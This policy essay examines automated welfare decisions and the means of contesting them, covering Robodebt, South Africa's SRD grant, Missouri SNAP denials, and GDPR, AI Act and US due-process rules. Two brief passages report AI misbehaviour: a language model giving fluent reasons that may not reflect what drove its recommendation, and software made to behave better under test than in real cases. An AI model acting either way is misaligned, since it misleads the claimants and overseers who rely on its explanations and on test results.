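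The San Diego notice passed the logical check without giving the man the one fact he needed. The explanation quoted from it contains no amounts, so he could not have learned from it that the county had counted his unemployment benefits. At the hearing, he said someone had told him those benefits would not count.

The hearing decision is much more useful. It traces his wages to his own report of 14 hours a week at $12 an hour and his unemployment benefits to a payment report dated 11 June 2020. It also shows how the county converted both to monthly amounts and cites the rule for each step. An agency could produce that record before it sends the notice instead of after an appeal.

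### A model decision record

The table shows a record for the claimant in the Robodebt example, after payslips for two of her 13 fortnights have proved a debt of A$1,000. The benefit rates, dates and version numbers are invented.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | 9 September 2026: claim back A$1,000 for 2–29 December 2025. Claim nothing for 1 July–1 December 2025. |
| Benefit paid | A$500 in each of 13 fortnights, 1 July–29 December 2025. Source: payment ledger, 1 September 2026. |
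| Earnings she reported | A$0 in each fortnight. Source: her 13 online reports, each stored with its date. |
| Earnings her employer reported | A$26,000 for 1 July 2025–30 June 2026. Source: tax office file, 20 July 2026. |
| Verified earnings | A$1,200 for 2–15 December and A$1,150 for 16–29 December. Source: payslips from the employer, 24 August 2026. |
| Unverified | Earnings in the 11 fortnights before 2 December. The employer found no payslips, and she did not answer a letter of 3 August. Bank statements, or a contract with a start date, could settle this. |
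| Rule | Full benefit of A$500 up to A$100 of earnings, then 50 cents less per dollar, reaching zero at A$1,100. Section and text in force on 1 July 2025. |
| Software | Data match 2.7 and rule engine 4.2. No risk score or language model. |
| Output and doubt | Before the payslips: overpaid by A$0–6,500. After them: A$1,000 proved, and a further A$0–5,500 possible but unverified. |
| Reviewer's action | Officer 3172 checked the name, tax number and dates on both payslips, and calculated the debt before opening the software's result. |
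| Reviewer's reasons | The payslips prove earnings above A$1,100 in both fortnights. The annual total does not show when she earned the rest, and her silence is not evidence. No penalty, because nothing shows why she reported no earnings. |
| Files kept for a re-run | Input data, rule code, software versions, settings, payslip images and a log of every later change. |

She can dispute each entry on specific grounds. The payslips may belong to another employee with the same name, or the officer may have used the wrong year's rule. If she shows that she earned only A$600 from 16 to 29 December, her entitlement for that fortnight was 500 − 0.5 × (600 − 100) = A$250, and the total debt falls to A$750. Anyone with the record can check that result without the agency's software.

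The record also protects the agency. If the employer later finds the missing payslips, an official can see which fortnights remained open and why, instead of starting again. The agency should add new evidence as a dated entry and leave earlier entries in place, so that a reviewer can still see what the first officer knew.

### The matching notice

The claimant does not need the version numbers in her letter. She needs the decision, the evidence for it, what the agency doesn't know and what she can do:

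> We paid you A$1,000 too much between 2 and 29 December 2025, and we are asking you to pay it back. We paid you A$500 for 2–15 December and A$500 for 16–29 December. You reported no earnings for those weeks, but your employer, [name], sent us payslips that show you earned A$1,200 in the first two weeks and A$1,150 in the second two. Under [section of the law], we cannot pay this benefit for any two weeks in which a person earns A$1,100 or more. We do not know what you earned between 1 July and 1 December 2025, and we are not asking you to pay anything back for that time. We ask you to check our figures and tell us if the payslips are not yours, if an amount or date is wrong, or if we have missed something. You can send a payslip, a bank statement, a contract or a letter from your employer. If you cannot get these, you can tell us and we will try to get them for you. If you give us different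 figures, we will tell you whether they change what you owe. For example, if you earned A$600 between 16 and 29 December, you would owe A$750. Our software worked out the amount, and an officer checked it against the payslips. You can ask for free copies of the payslips and the full record of this decision. If you disagree, you can ask for a review by [date], and you do not have to pay while we review the decision. You can speak to a person on [number] or get free independent advice on [number].

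Unlike the Michigan questionnaire, the notice contains no question about whether she lied. It includes the 11 unverified fortnights so she knows the agency has not treated missing information as a debt. An agency should test the wording on claimants before using it, to check whether they can say how much they owe, what the evidence is and what they could do next.

### When a language model gives the reasons

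The software in this example only matched records and did arithmetic. If a language model had read the file and recommended the debt, it could also have written fluent reasons for it. But a model generates its reasons the same way as its answer, by producing text that is likely to follow what came before, and this doesn't guarantee that the reasons describe how it reached the answer. Its recommendation might depend on how the claimant writes, even if the reason it gives is her income.

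An agency can partly test whether a model's stated reason affected its recommendation by changing the fact cited. If the stated deciding factor is the A$1,150 payslip, staff can change the amount to A$50 and run the file several times. If the recommendation stays the same, the stated reason is suspect, although another fact in the file might have been enough on its own. If the recommendation changes, the payslip had some influence, but other things may have too.

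The decision record should therefore store the model's reasons as part of its output, along with the model version, the full prompt and the documents it received. An official should check the agency's own reasons against the evidence and the law. The agency isn't ready to make a decision that makes sense only with the model's text. If a vendor withdraws the model and nobody can run it again, a reviewer can still check the evidence, such as a payslip, and the rule that was applied.

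An organisation still has to explain its use of a score when an official signs the decision. Stewart considers a case in which a small change to the file moves the score a lot, but the organisation insists that a person reached the same conclusion independently. The organisation then has to explain why the score is so sensitive if it influenced that person, or why it uses the score at all if it did not.

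### Secrecy, gaming, privacy and overload

Vendors who object that these disclosures expose trade secrets have a weak case when it comes to the facts and rules behind a benefits decision, since the facts are about the claimant and the rules are public law. They have a stronger case for the inner workings of a commercial model, but testing a model with changed inputs reveals its outputs and not its code. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that wider access may expose proprietary information, but argue that it may not be right to automate a decision if the decision-maker cannot give people what they need to contest it. An agency can avoid much of the dispute by requiring access and the storage of old versions in the purchase contract.

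Gaming is a more serious concern, at least for risk scores. A fraudster who learns that living more than 10 kilometres from the nursery raises the score can claim to live closer. Stewart would limit the number of tests and, for fraud detection, have licensed representatives run them on claimants' behalf. Stewart also points to fair housing testing, in which US testers have sent landlords matched applications since 1968 without the gaming that critics feared. That precedent is more reassuring for tests that expose discrimination than for tests that could help people hide fraud. Huang and Grote add that any limit on tests makes it harder to find a real error, and that better-off people can usually better exploit what they learn.

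Agencies could reasonably keep secret some details of how they flag files for review, as long as they disclose all the evidence behind a decision. A claimant who knows the income rule still can't change a payslip that her employer has already issued. But this compromise works only if a flag never counts against the claimant, and in Michigan, flagged claimants could be found to have committed fraud because they did not reply. Agencies and vendors can also cheat by making the software behave better in tests than in real cases, so Stewart wants regulators to run unannounced checks.

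Privacy is partly a technical problem, because someone who can query a model many times may be able to infer information about the people in its training data. Limiting the number of queries reduces that risk. A more ordinary danger is that a detailed letter goes to an old address, so the agency can keep the letter short and release the full record once it has confirmed who is asking. If the evidence came from a tip, the agency may have to withhold the informant's name, but it should still tell the claimant what the informant alleged, for example that her brother has lived with her since May.

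Agencies may also worry about getting too many requests. Stewart estimates demand from credit reporting, where about 200 million US consumers file some 8 million disputes a year, a rate of 4%, at a cost of $5 to $10 each. Demand would probably be higher in benefits, where more people have just lost money they need for food. But even if half of 100,000 people with adverse decisions asked for a test or a full record, and each request cost $50, the total would be $2.5 million, or $25 per adverse decision. That is less than half of the $60 assumed earlier for a single human review.

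Claimants can be overloaded too. Someone who has just lost her benefit is unlikely to design 50 tests, and in a long record she may miss the one wrong figure that matters. For many people, the two phone numbers will be the most useful parts of the notice, because an adviser can ask about a payslip that the claimant would never have thought to send.

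## Appeals: access, new evidence and correction beyond one case

A claimant who knows which facts and rule the agency used still needs someone who can change the decision. Appeal bodies differ widely in how often they change decisions. In Australia, tribunal members rejected income averaging in 79% of the Robodebt cases that the Royal Commission counted. South Africa pays a monthly grant to adults with almost no income, and 99% of appeals over it fail, according to the claimants' lawyer Jason Brickhill (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). Neither rate measures how many of the agencies' original decisions were wrong.

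### What an overturn rate leaves out

Suppose two agencies each make 100,000 adverse decisions, and the reviewers who hear appeals are always right.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| False denials | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| Appeals by people wrongly refused | 600 (12%) | 600 (1.5%) |
| Appeals by people rightly refused | 200 | 200 |
| Overturn rate | 75% | 75% |

Agency B makes eight times as many mistakes, but the overturn rates are identical. If *q* is the share of adverse decisions that are wrong, *a* the share of wronged people who appeal and *b* the share of the others who do, then

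overturn rate = *qa* ÷ (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*).

An agency cannot calculate *q* from this without knowing *a* and *b*, which it can learn only by investigating a random sample of its denials. The successful appeals do show that each agency made at least 600 mistakes, or 0.6% of its decisions.

An appeal can overturn a decision that was made carefully. If the claimant brings a new payslip to the hearing, for example, the first official may have read the old file correctly. Appeal bodies should record whether they changed a decision because of new evidence, a misread file or a misapplied rule, since each has a different remedy.

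Low overturn rates are just as ambiguous. Brickhill told the court that database errors may wrongly exclude as many as 33% of applicants. If a third of those who appeal were wrongly refused, a reliable review would overturn about 330,000 of the million appeals each month, but only about 10,000 are overturned. The 33% is one side's upper estimate and refers to applicants, not to people who appeal, but the gap is large enough to suspect that the appeal process repeats the original mistake.

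### Why wronged people don't appeal

Only about one in 2,000 Robodebt debts reached the tribunal. Not appealing a small debt can be sensible. If the warehouse worker with a $180 debt gives herself an even chance of winning, she can expect to gain $90 from an appeal, the same amount she would lose by missing a six-hour shift at $15 an hour. Other people never see the letter, assume the computer is right, or fear trouble with an agency they depend on. Carney cites research that attributes the failure of legal checks on automated welfare in several countries partly to complicated procedures and a lack of legal aid.

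Making appeals easier increases their number. South Africans can appeal online, and they file a million appeals a month, which is a lot for a system with about 15 million people in it, of whom about 8.5 million receive the grant. The agency reassesses people every month, so some presumably appeal repeatedly.

### The parts of a working appeal

A claimant first needs money to live on while she waits for her appeal. Suppose an agency stops a benefit of $212 a month and the appeal takes three months. If the agency keeps paying and she loses, she owes $636, which it can recover in instalments. But if it stops paying and she wins, the $636 arrives too late to buy the food she needed. Pausing the recovery of a disputed debt burdens the agency even less, because it only delays repayment. Because continued payments can leave her with a larger debt, the notice should warn her and let her decline them.

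Claimants need an appeal deadline they can meet. It should run from the day they receive the notice, and the agency should extend it for those who cannot reach its staff. Michigan's 30-day limit for protesting fraud findings met neither condition.

An appeal is useful only if the applicant can submit new evidence and the reviewer can replace the result. In Australia's aged care system, applicants can give an assessor new answers, but nobody can override the algorithm's result. A reviewer who can replace the result but sees only the original file cannot learn that a deposit was a loan rather than income.

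Finally, the agency has to repay what it took, including penalties and seized tax refunds, and correct the record so that the error doesn't recur. A favourable decision does not guarantee payment. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), a case in the High Court of South Africa, both sides accepted that each month 10% to 15% of approved applicants did not receive their grant.

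### South Africa's appeal on the same evidence

The Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant began in May 2020 as pandemic relief. It pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults under 60 whose income is no more than R624 a month. People apply online, and software checks government databases and the applicants' bank accounts.

In April 2022 new regulations made applications online-only and cut the income limit from R595 to R350. A later settlement led to the present limit. Applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes the fall to the digital process and gives a starting figure of 16 million recipients, but this is close to the court's figure of 15.8 million applications. The lower income limit must also explain part of the fall.

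The bank check could treat any deposit as income. Suppose a woman with no earnings receives R700 from her brother to buy medicine for their mother. The software rejects her application because the deposit exceeds the R624 limit. A letter from her brother could explain the deposit, but the application form had no place for one, and regulation 6(c) barred her from submitting anything on appeal that she had not supplied with the application. Even an independent tribunal reviewing her case would not have the explanation.

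In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala ruled that income means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, so the R700 would not count. He struck down the bank and database checks and the online-only rule. He also deleted the word "not" from regulation 6(c), so that people may submit new evidence. The government had conceded that its appeal process was too narrow, and Twala wrote that an appeal should be a complete rehearing with a fresh decision on the merits. He added that even a better appeal would come too late for many applicants, which is a good reason to improve first decisions as well.

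Striking down the checks altogether went further than the problem required. Twala accepted that a public grant needs safeguards against fraud, and a deposit is a fair reason to ask an applicant where the money came from. The claimants had proposed a narrower alternative, that the agency ignore the bank results until it fixed the faults.

The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, its lawyers acknowledged that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said that applicants could appeal and have their information corrected (allAfrica's *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*, 2026). According to Roberts, the applicant updates the relevant database and the tribunal then checks the databases again. This would help someone whose old payroll record still lists them as employed, but not the woman with the R700, because her bank's record is accurate and the mistake was to count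 the money as income.

The government also warned that replacing automation with human processing would cause "administrative paralysis". At ten minutes each, assessing 15 million people every month would take about 15,600 full-time staff. Reviewing a million appeals would take about 1,040, and fewer if the first check led to fewer appeals. The objection is therefore much stronger against processing every case manually, which the claimants had not asked for, than against a proper appeal. Brickhill said the order would simply let new applicants who can't apply online do so in person.

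The Treasury estimates that meeting the claimants' demands could cost up to R139 billion a year, depending on how far the grant and the income limit rise, so the estimate does not measure the cost of better appeals. Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the Supreme Court of Appeal had not ruled by 25 November 2026. The government is also holding back its plan for a permanent replacement for the grant until the judgment.

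### Missouri's missed interviews

In Missouri the obstacle was the overloaded phone line that the state's social services department uses to interview SNAP applicants. The software automatically denies an application if the interview isn't completed within 30 days, no matter how often the applicant has tried to complete it. In July 2023 more than half of all denials were for missed interviews, according to *Holmes v. Knodell* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri).

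That month the average caller waited over 50 minutes, and the phone system turned away 64,053 calls to the interview line. When the line was busy, the system estimated a caller's wait, added two hours, and hung up if the total went past closing time. With a one-hour wait and a 6 p.m. closing time, it would turn away anyone who called after 3 p.m. The department also called applicants, but it called most of them only once and never called back anyone who said they had no time to talk.

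The department denied Mary Holmes's application in February 2022, although she had called at least 11 times in the month after she applied and sometimes held for more than two hours. It approved her in March 2023, after she sued. An ordinary appeal could easily have missed the problem, because the file correctly showed that she had not been interviewed. A reviewer would have needed the phone records to see why. The reviewer could then have reopened her application, but could not have hired more staff to answer other applicants' calls.

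The court ruled against the state in May 2024. A year later, in *Holmes v. Bax* (2025), it found no progress and ordered changes. The state had to answer 90% of callers within 20 minutes and reject no more than 20% of applications for missed interviews. It also could not deny an applicant for missing the interview if she had made reasonable attempts to complete it, for example if the phone system had turned her away more than once or had twice kept her on hold for over 15 minutes. Callers to the interview line enter a case number or Social Security number, which the department could have used to identify them and block automatic denials.

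The 20% limit is less demanding than it looks. The court noted that in March 2025 the state had rejected 48.22% of applications solely for missed interviews, but this figure is probably a share of denials, because the court had told the state to report that share. If the state denied half of all applications, 48% of denials would be 24% of applications, only slightly above the limit. An order like this needs to specify whether its percentage is a share of applications or of denials.

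On 19 August 2026 an appeals court threw out the injunction, upheld part of the 2024 ruling, reversed part and sent the case back to the lower court (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, *Holmes v. Bax*, 2026). It agreed that Holmes and another applicant, Denise Davis, had suffered a harm that a court could remedy. But it removed the nonprofit Empower Missouri from the case, because spending money to oppose a policy does not by itself give an organisation the right to sue.

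Systemic faults can be hard to challenge in court because an organisation that sees the pattern may have no right to sue, while an agency can settle with the individuals who do. In a Missouri lawsuit, all three individual plaintiffs got interviews and benefits after joining, and the state then argued that their claims were moot. Australia's government had tried a similar tactic in the Masterton case over Robodebt.

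*As holidays approach, more Missourians are applying for SNAP* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that in November 2026 more people in the state were applying but fewer were getting approved. Advocates suspect that extra paperwork is keeping eligible people out.

### Hearings and management

The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw reached a general version of this conclusion by studying US disability insurance. According to Daw and colleagues, he argued that burdensome appeals uncover only a small fraction of an agency's errors. Whether a mass program is fair, accurate and prompt depends on how the whole system performs, so the agency has to monitor its decisions continuously and correct the causes of error. Mashaw called this the "management side of due process".

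Agency A's numbers show why this is persuasive. Its appeals correct 600 of 5,000 false denials. Preventing one in eight would spare 625 people, including those who would never have appealed, and none would have to wait for a hearing.

But managers may measure the wrong thing or fail to act on what they find. SNAP's payment error rate excludes false denials. Missouri's department knew in early 2023 that its interview line was badly understaffed, but two years later the court still could not identify a single relevant change. Robodebt's managers energetically pursued their savings target. An appeal brings in a person the agency did not choose to study and a reviewer it does not control. It is also the best place to consider unusual circumstances that no performance measure anticipated.

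Carney reaches a similar view of Australia after Robodebt, concluding that recent reforms have restored adequate ways to correct individual decisions but have neglected systemic harm and its causes. To test the reforms, he imagines another flawed automated scheme and asks how people would discover that it was automated, how they could get a decision reviewed, how one review would lead to wider action, and whether the government would necessarily fix a flaw once someone exposed it.

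His proposals include transparency about algorithms and more proactive oversight, possibly by new regulatory bodies. He also warns that legal remedies have limited effect without political and managerial control. This usefully corrects Mashaw, because good management depends on ministers wanting accurate decisions, and on people being able to object when ministers don't.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that US courts give more deference to agencies that audit their AI systems against set standards. One evaluation can serve many decisions, so the work of oversight grows more slowly than the number of cases. But an audit may cover too little. Missouri's software worked as its designers intended when it denied people after 30 days, and it could have passed an audit of its eligibility calculations while applicants were still on hold.

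### From one successful appeal to everyone affected

Appeals and management could be connected by a rule that makes one successful appeal trigger a search for everyone hit by the same fault. Such a rule could work as follows:

1. The reviewer states whether the fault was particular to the claimant, such as a payslip from someone with the same name, or could affect others, such as a wrongly coded rule.
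2. If others could be affected, the agency stops making decisions that depend on the fault and pauses the recovery of existing debts.
3. It searches its decision records for the same rule, data source, software version or procedure.
4. Where the stored facts are enough, it recalculates the benefit and pays what it owes without requiring an application. Where they are not, it contacts the person and helps to find the evidence. A debt it cannot prove lapses.
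5. It publishes the ruling and the number of people found. An outside auditor checks a random sample of the cases that the search left out.

Carney's first tribunal ruling against averaging came in March 2017. If officials had then searched for debts whose only evidence of income was an average, they would have started with roughly 100,000 people, and the scheme would not have run for another 32 months.

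The rule would work even if few people appealed. If a fault affects *n* people, each appeals with probability *a*, and each appeal succeeds with probability *w*, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *aw*)^*n*,

assuming that the appeals are independent. With Robodebt's figures of one appeal per 2,000 debts and a 79% success rate, a fault affecting 10,000 people has a 98% chance of producing a successful appeal. About four people would win, and the search could then reach the other 9,996. A fault affecting only 500 people has just an 18% chance of coming to light this way, so the agency still needs random audits. And if the appeal body has to rely on the same faulty check, *w* is zero and no number of appeals will trigger the search.

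A single reviewer may be wrong. Tribunal members accepted Robodebt's income averaging in 114 cases, and a mistaken ruling against the agency could be expensive. The agency should therefore be able to ask a higher body for a quick, public ruling, but debt recovery should stay paused until then. Agencies could also avoid the duty to search for other affected cases by conceding strong cases early, so that duty should apply to settlements and internal reconsiderations as well as tribunal rulings.

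The search can also find people the agency overpaid because of the fault. If the agency demanded that money back, claimants would have reason to fear one another's appeals. It would be fairer to correct only future payments, unless the person had deliberately deceived the agency.

In Missouri, the equivalent search would look for people who were denied for missing an interview and who also appear among the identified callers the phone system turned away. Reopening their applications would give them the interview they had tried to get, though some might still be found ineligible.

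### AI for claimants and appeal bodies

A claimant could use a language model to compare a notice with her records, list the facts in dispute and draft an appeal. But in the experiment by Afane and colleagues, one general-purpose model usually classified claimants as ineligible when critical facts were merely missing. A person who got that answer might drop an appeal she could have won. Newer models may do better, but a developer should test how often a tool discourages valid appeals.

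Even a perfect assistant cannot increase an agency's capacity. The chatbot on Missouri's website could book appointments, but there were only 15 phone slots an hour statewide, shared with other kinds of business. That is 180 slots in a 12-hour day, while the department's automatic dialler usually had 1,300 to 2,500 calls to make. The scheduler also did not account for applicants' deadlines, so it could offer an appointment on a date after the application had lapsed.

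Other tools would help the appeal body. Nevada, for example, has pursued one that drafts rulings in unemployment insurance appeals. The main danger is that the draft repeats the original mistake and the referee, the official who hears the appeal, accepts it. The Los Angeles trial, in which caseworkers were less accurate with wrong suggestions than with none, gives a rough idea of the risk. If referees reacted to drafts as those caseworkers did to suggestions, they would correct fewer mistakes with drafts than without them if more than about 65% of the drafts in wrongly decided cases repeated the mistake. Referees should do better than the caseworkers, who answered from memory, because they can look up the law and question witnesses. But a draft is more likely to repeat the mistake if the tool reads only the original file or uses the same model that helped make the first decision.

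Agreement with past rulings would be a poor test of such a tool, because a tool that rejected every South African appeal would match 99% of the rulings there. A better test would repeat Colorado's blind comparison using referees and old appeals, and include cases where the first decision is known to be wrong.

Searching case records may be a safer first use of AI than drafting. Caputo expects AI to let outsiders examine large sets of records at much lower cost. An appeal body could use it to find pending cases that share a fault, such as a bank check that counts loans as income, and a person could open each file to confirm the match. Grouping cases this way would also help with the extra appeals that claimants' own AI tools are likely to produce, because one ruling could settle many of them.

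## What the law already requires

Claimants already have legal rights to some of these protections, but the rights differ by country and several do not apply yet. In the European Union, most come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and the AI Act, which takes effect in stages until 2028. Americans rely mainly on constitutional due process and on program rules that predate current AI tools. Australia has accepted recommendations for a general law but has not passed one.

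### A human decision

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing a benefit clearly counts as such an effect, so the agency that makes the decision must respect this right. But a government can pass a law authorising such decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. The conditions are stricter if the decision relies on health data, as it does in most disability claims.

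The rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an agency could try to avoid it by having an official sign everything. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. A lender had turned down a loan applicant after receiving information from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied a score and the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation from anyone, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not count as having made a decision. The Court also held that a law authorising automated decisions must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their view and challenge the result.

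The Court did not set a percentage for "strongly", but in the SCHUFA case a low score led to a refusal almost every time. If caseworkers stopped the benefit in 95 of every 100 cases that a tool flagged as ineligible, the flag would probably count as the decision. A score that only selects files for a full check is harder to classify. Dutch officials never saw the childcare risk score and often left the benefit unchanged, so they did not draw strongly on it in this sense. A parent could still argue that the selection itself had a significant effect, because it could delay a first payment for months.

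The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with looser rules that took effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations can now automate most significant decisions without a specific legal ground if they inform the person, let her respond, and give her a way to obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that use health data or other sensitive data remain restricted. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Rubber-stamping by a person does not count, but ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The change matters less for benefits than for banking, because the Social Security Act 1998 had already authorised computers to make benefit decisions.

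AI vendors impose a similar duty by contract. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including essential government services, without human review. Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy requires customers with high-risk uses to have a qualified professional review the output and to disclose that they used AI. Its list of high-risk uses does not name public benefits, but decisions about entitlement probably fall under its legal category. These requirements cover only output that reaches consumers, so a case summary for a caseworker may be exempt.

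The agency owes these duties to the vendor, so a claimant cannot enforce them. Neither policy specifies how much time or evidence the reviewer needs. An agency could therefore comply even if its reviewers caught as few errors as the caseworkers in the Los Angeles trial did.

### An explanation

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to a copy of their data and, for automated decisions, to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a plain account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far a change in her data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complex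 formula would not.

Such an answer is a counterfactual explanation and may not reveal a wrong wage on file, but people can often find that kind of error by using their right to a copy of the data. The ruling also makes it harder to withhold information as a trade secret, because a company that claims one has to give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides what the person may see.

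The right to information about the logic is certain to apply only to decisions that Article 22 covers. If a caseworker has genuinely weighed the evidence, the claimant may not be able to use this right. Article 86 of the AI Act is broader because it also covers human decisions based on the output of a high-risk system. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide written before this year's amendments, explains that the person can demand a clear account of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The organisation that uses the system must provide this explanation, and the developer only has to give that organisation the information it needs to do so.

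It is unclear whether a benefits claimant can use Article 86 yet. The amended *Article 113* sets a general start date of 2 August 2026 for the Act and lists no exception for Article 86. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify benefits systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. An agency could argue that the right covers no benefits systems before then. A claimant could reply that legislators postponed other provisions by name but not Article 86.

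### Notice and a hearing before the money stops

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state must hold a hearing before it cuts off welfare. New York City had been giving recipients seven days' notice and a chance to object in writing. The Court found this inadequate because someone with no other means of support cannot wait for a hearing after payments stop. The recipient must be able to speak, present evidence and question opposing witnesses. An impartial official must then base the decision on the evidence from the hearing and give reasons. An agency that relied on a risk score would struggle to meet this standard if nobody at the hearing could explain the score.

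The Court refused to extend this protection to disability insurance in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), and set out three factors that courts still use to decide how much process is due:

1. how much the person stands to lose;
2. the risk of error under the current procedure, and how far another safeguard would reduce it;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

The Court allowed the hearing to take place after disability insurance benefits were cut off, because the benefits did not depend on financial need and the decisions rested largely on doctors' written reports.

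Suppose software automatically closes SNAP cases when a data match shows too much income, and a claimant argues that a caseworker should check before her case is closed. The first factor favours her because she may lose money for food. The other two depend on how often the software is wrong. If 10% of its closures are wrong and a check would catch half of them, 100 checks prevent five false denials. At the invented costs used earlier ($60 for a review and $3,000 for a false denial), the checks cost $6,000 and avoid $15,000 of harm. If 2% are wrong, the same checks still cost $6,000 but prevent one false denial, avoiding $3,000 of harm.

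Judges do not calculate this way, and the Court in *Mathews* added that cost alone is not decisive. But the example shows that the result depends heavily on an error rate that few agencies measure. The Court also judged procedures by their risk of error in typical cases, so a system that worked well for people with steady wages but badly for a small group of shift workers might pass.

*Goldberg* concerned people already on welfare. The Supreme Court has never decided whether first-time applicants have the same constitutional protection, but many lower courts have ruled that they do. The Missouri applicants won their 2024 ruling on that basis.

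Federal regulations set notice and appeal rules that apply whatever software a state uses. SNAP agencies generally have to give at least ten days' notice before they cut a benefit. A household has 90 days to request a hearing, and it usually keeps the old amount while it waits if it asks before the cut takes effect. Medicaid has similar rules, and its notices must state the specific reasons for the action and the regulation that supports it. SNAP also requires civil servants to determine eligibility, which is the closest these regulations come to requiring a human decision.

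Another federal law, the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, addresses unreliable matches. An agency that finds a discrepancy through a formal match with federal records generally cannot cut a benefit until it has independently verified the information. It must also tell the person what it found and give her time to contest it. Robodebt could not have worked as designed if Australia had had such a rule for tax records.

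The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 includes a weaker protection for Medicaid enrollees. It set a work requirement for many adults to begin in January 2027. If a state cannot confirm that an enrolled person meets the requirement, it must give her notice and 30 days to show that she meets it or is exempt, and must keep covering her during that time. After the 30 days, the state can count missing evidence against her.

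### Logs, oversight and impact assessments

The AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The developer must design such a system to log events automatically and to let people understand its limits and override its output. The agency must assign oversight to staff with the competence, training and authority to do it. Before first using the system, the agency must assess its likely effect on fundamental rights. It must also tell claimants that it uses the system in decisions about them.

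The agency must keep the logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Six months is too short for benefits, where a dispute can concern payments made years earlier, as in Robodebt.

The Act also leaves out much of the software that has harmed claimants. Its definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, so Robodebt's averaging would almost certainly fall outside it. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply, because it covers any automated processing. A developer can also claim an exemption from the Act's high-risk category for a tool that only does preparatory work, such as summarising a file. Tools that profile people can't be exempted, so a risk score for individual claimants is always high-risk.

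None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them for benefits systems to 2 December 2027. Developers were supposed to have technical standards to follow by the original date. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They didn't publish the first harmonised standard, on quality management, until October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

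Agencies may have even longer for the tools they already use. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, points to a grace period for existing systems, and the Act as first adopted gave public authorities until August 2030 to make theirs comply. This gives agencies an incentive to buy systems before the deadline.

*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, lists a broader legal basis for using sensitive data to detect and correct bias, which took effect in July 2026. Agencies that use high-risk systems can now rely on it, where previously only developers could. For example, an agency could use data on ethnic origin to test whether its tool wrongly flags some groups more often than others, if it has no less intrusive way to find out. The amendment does not require such tests.

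American federal agencies have comparable duties under a White House budget office memorandum of April 2025. For "high-impact" AI, which includes systems that largely determine access to government benefits, they must test the system before use, assess its impact, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. Caputo reports that the agencies' latest inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them high-impact. But the memorandum binds only federal agencies, and states run SNAP and Medicaid.

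Caputo would go further, with two proposals that are not law. The first would require a dossier recording each AI system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. Under the second, if a new version of a model changed outcomes so much that it effectively amended the rule it applies, the agency would have to go through the legal process for changing a rule.

### Legal authority and public disclosure

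Governments owe some duties to the public as a whole, because people cannot object to a system they do not know about. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine data from many agencies and produce reports on people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, and the law did not require it to tell people that it had processed their data. Outsiders therefore could not check whether SyRI discriminated, which was a serious concern because the government had used it only in poor neighbourhoods.

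The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. The judgment still allows a parliament to authorise risk scoring with better safeguards, and because it came from a trial court, it does not bind courts elsewhere. But unlike Article 22, it protects everyone whose data a system uses, including people the system never flags.

In Australia, the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation (recommendation 17.1). Under the same recommendation, where agencies automate decisions, people should have a clear path to review, websites should explain the process in plain language, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. The Commission also recommended that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to audit these systems for technical quality, fairness, bias and usability (recommendation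 17.2). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) accepted both recommendations. Since both were only to "consider" reform, accepting them did not commit the government to legislate.

Three years later there is neither a general law nor a dedicated auditor. A public consultation drew more than 40 submissions, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform*. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that in July 2026 the government tasked the Attorney-General with developing a framework for federal agencies. The industry minister, Tim Ayres, described the framework as a code of practice for the whole public service in The Nightly's *AI used in public service and federal agencies faces new rules*. Unless legislation backs the code, claimants may be unable to enforce it.

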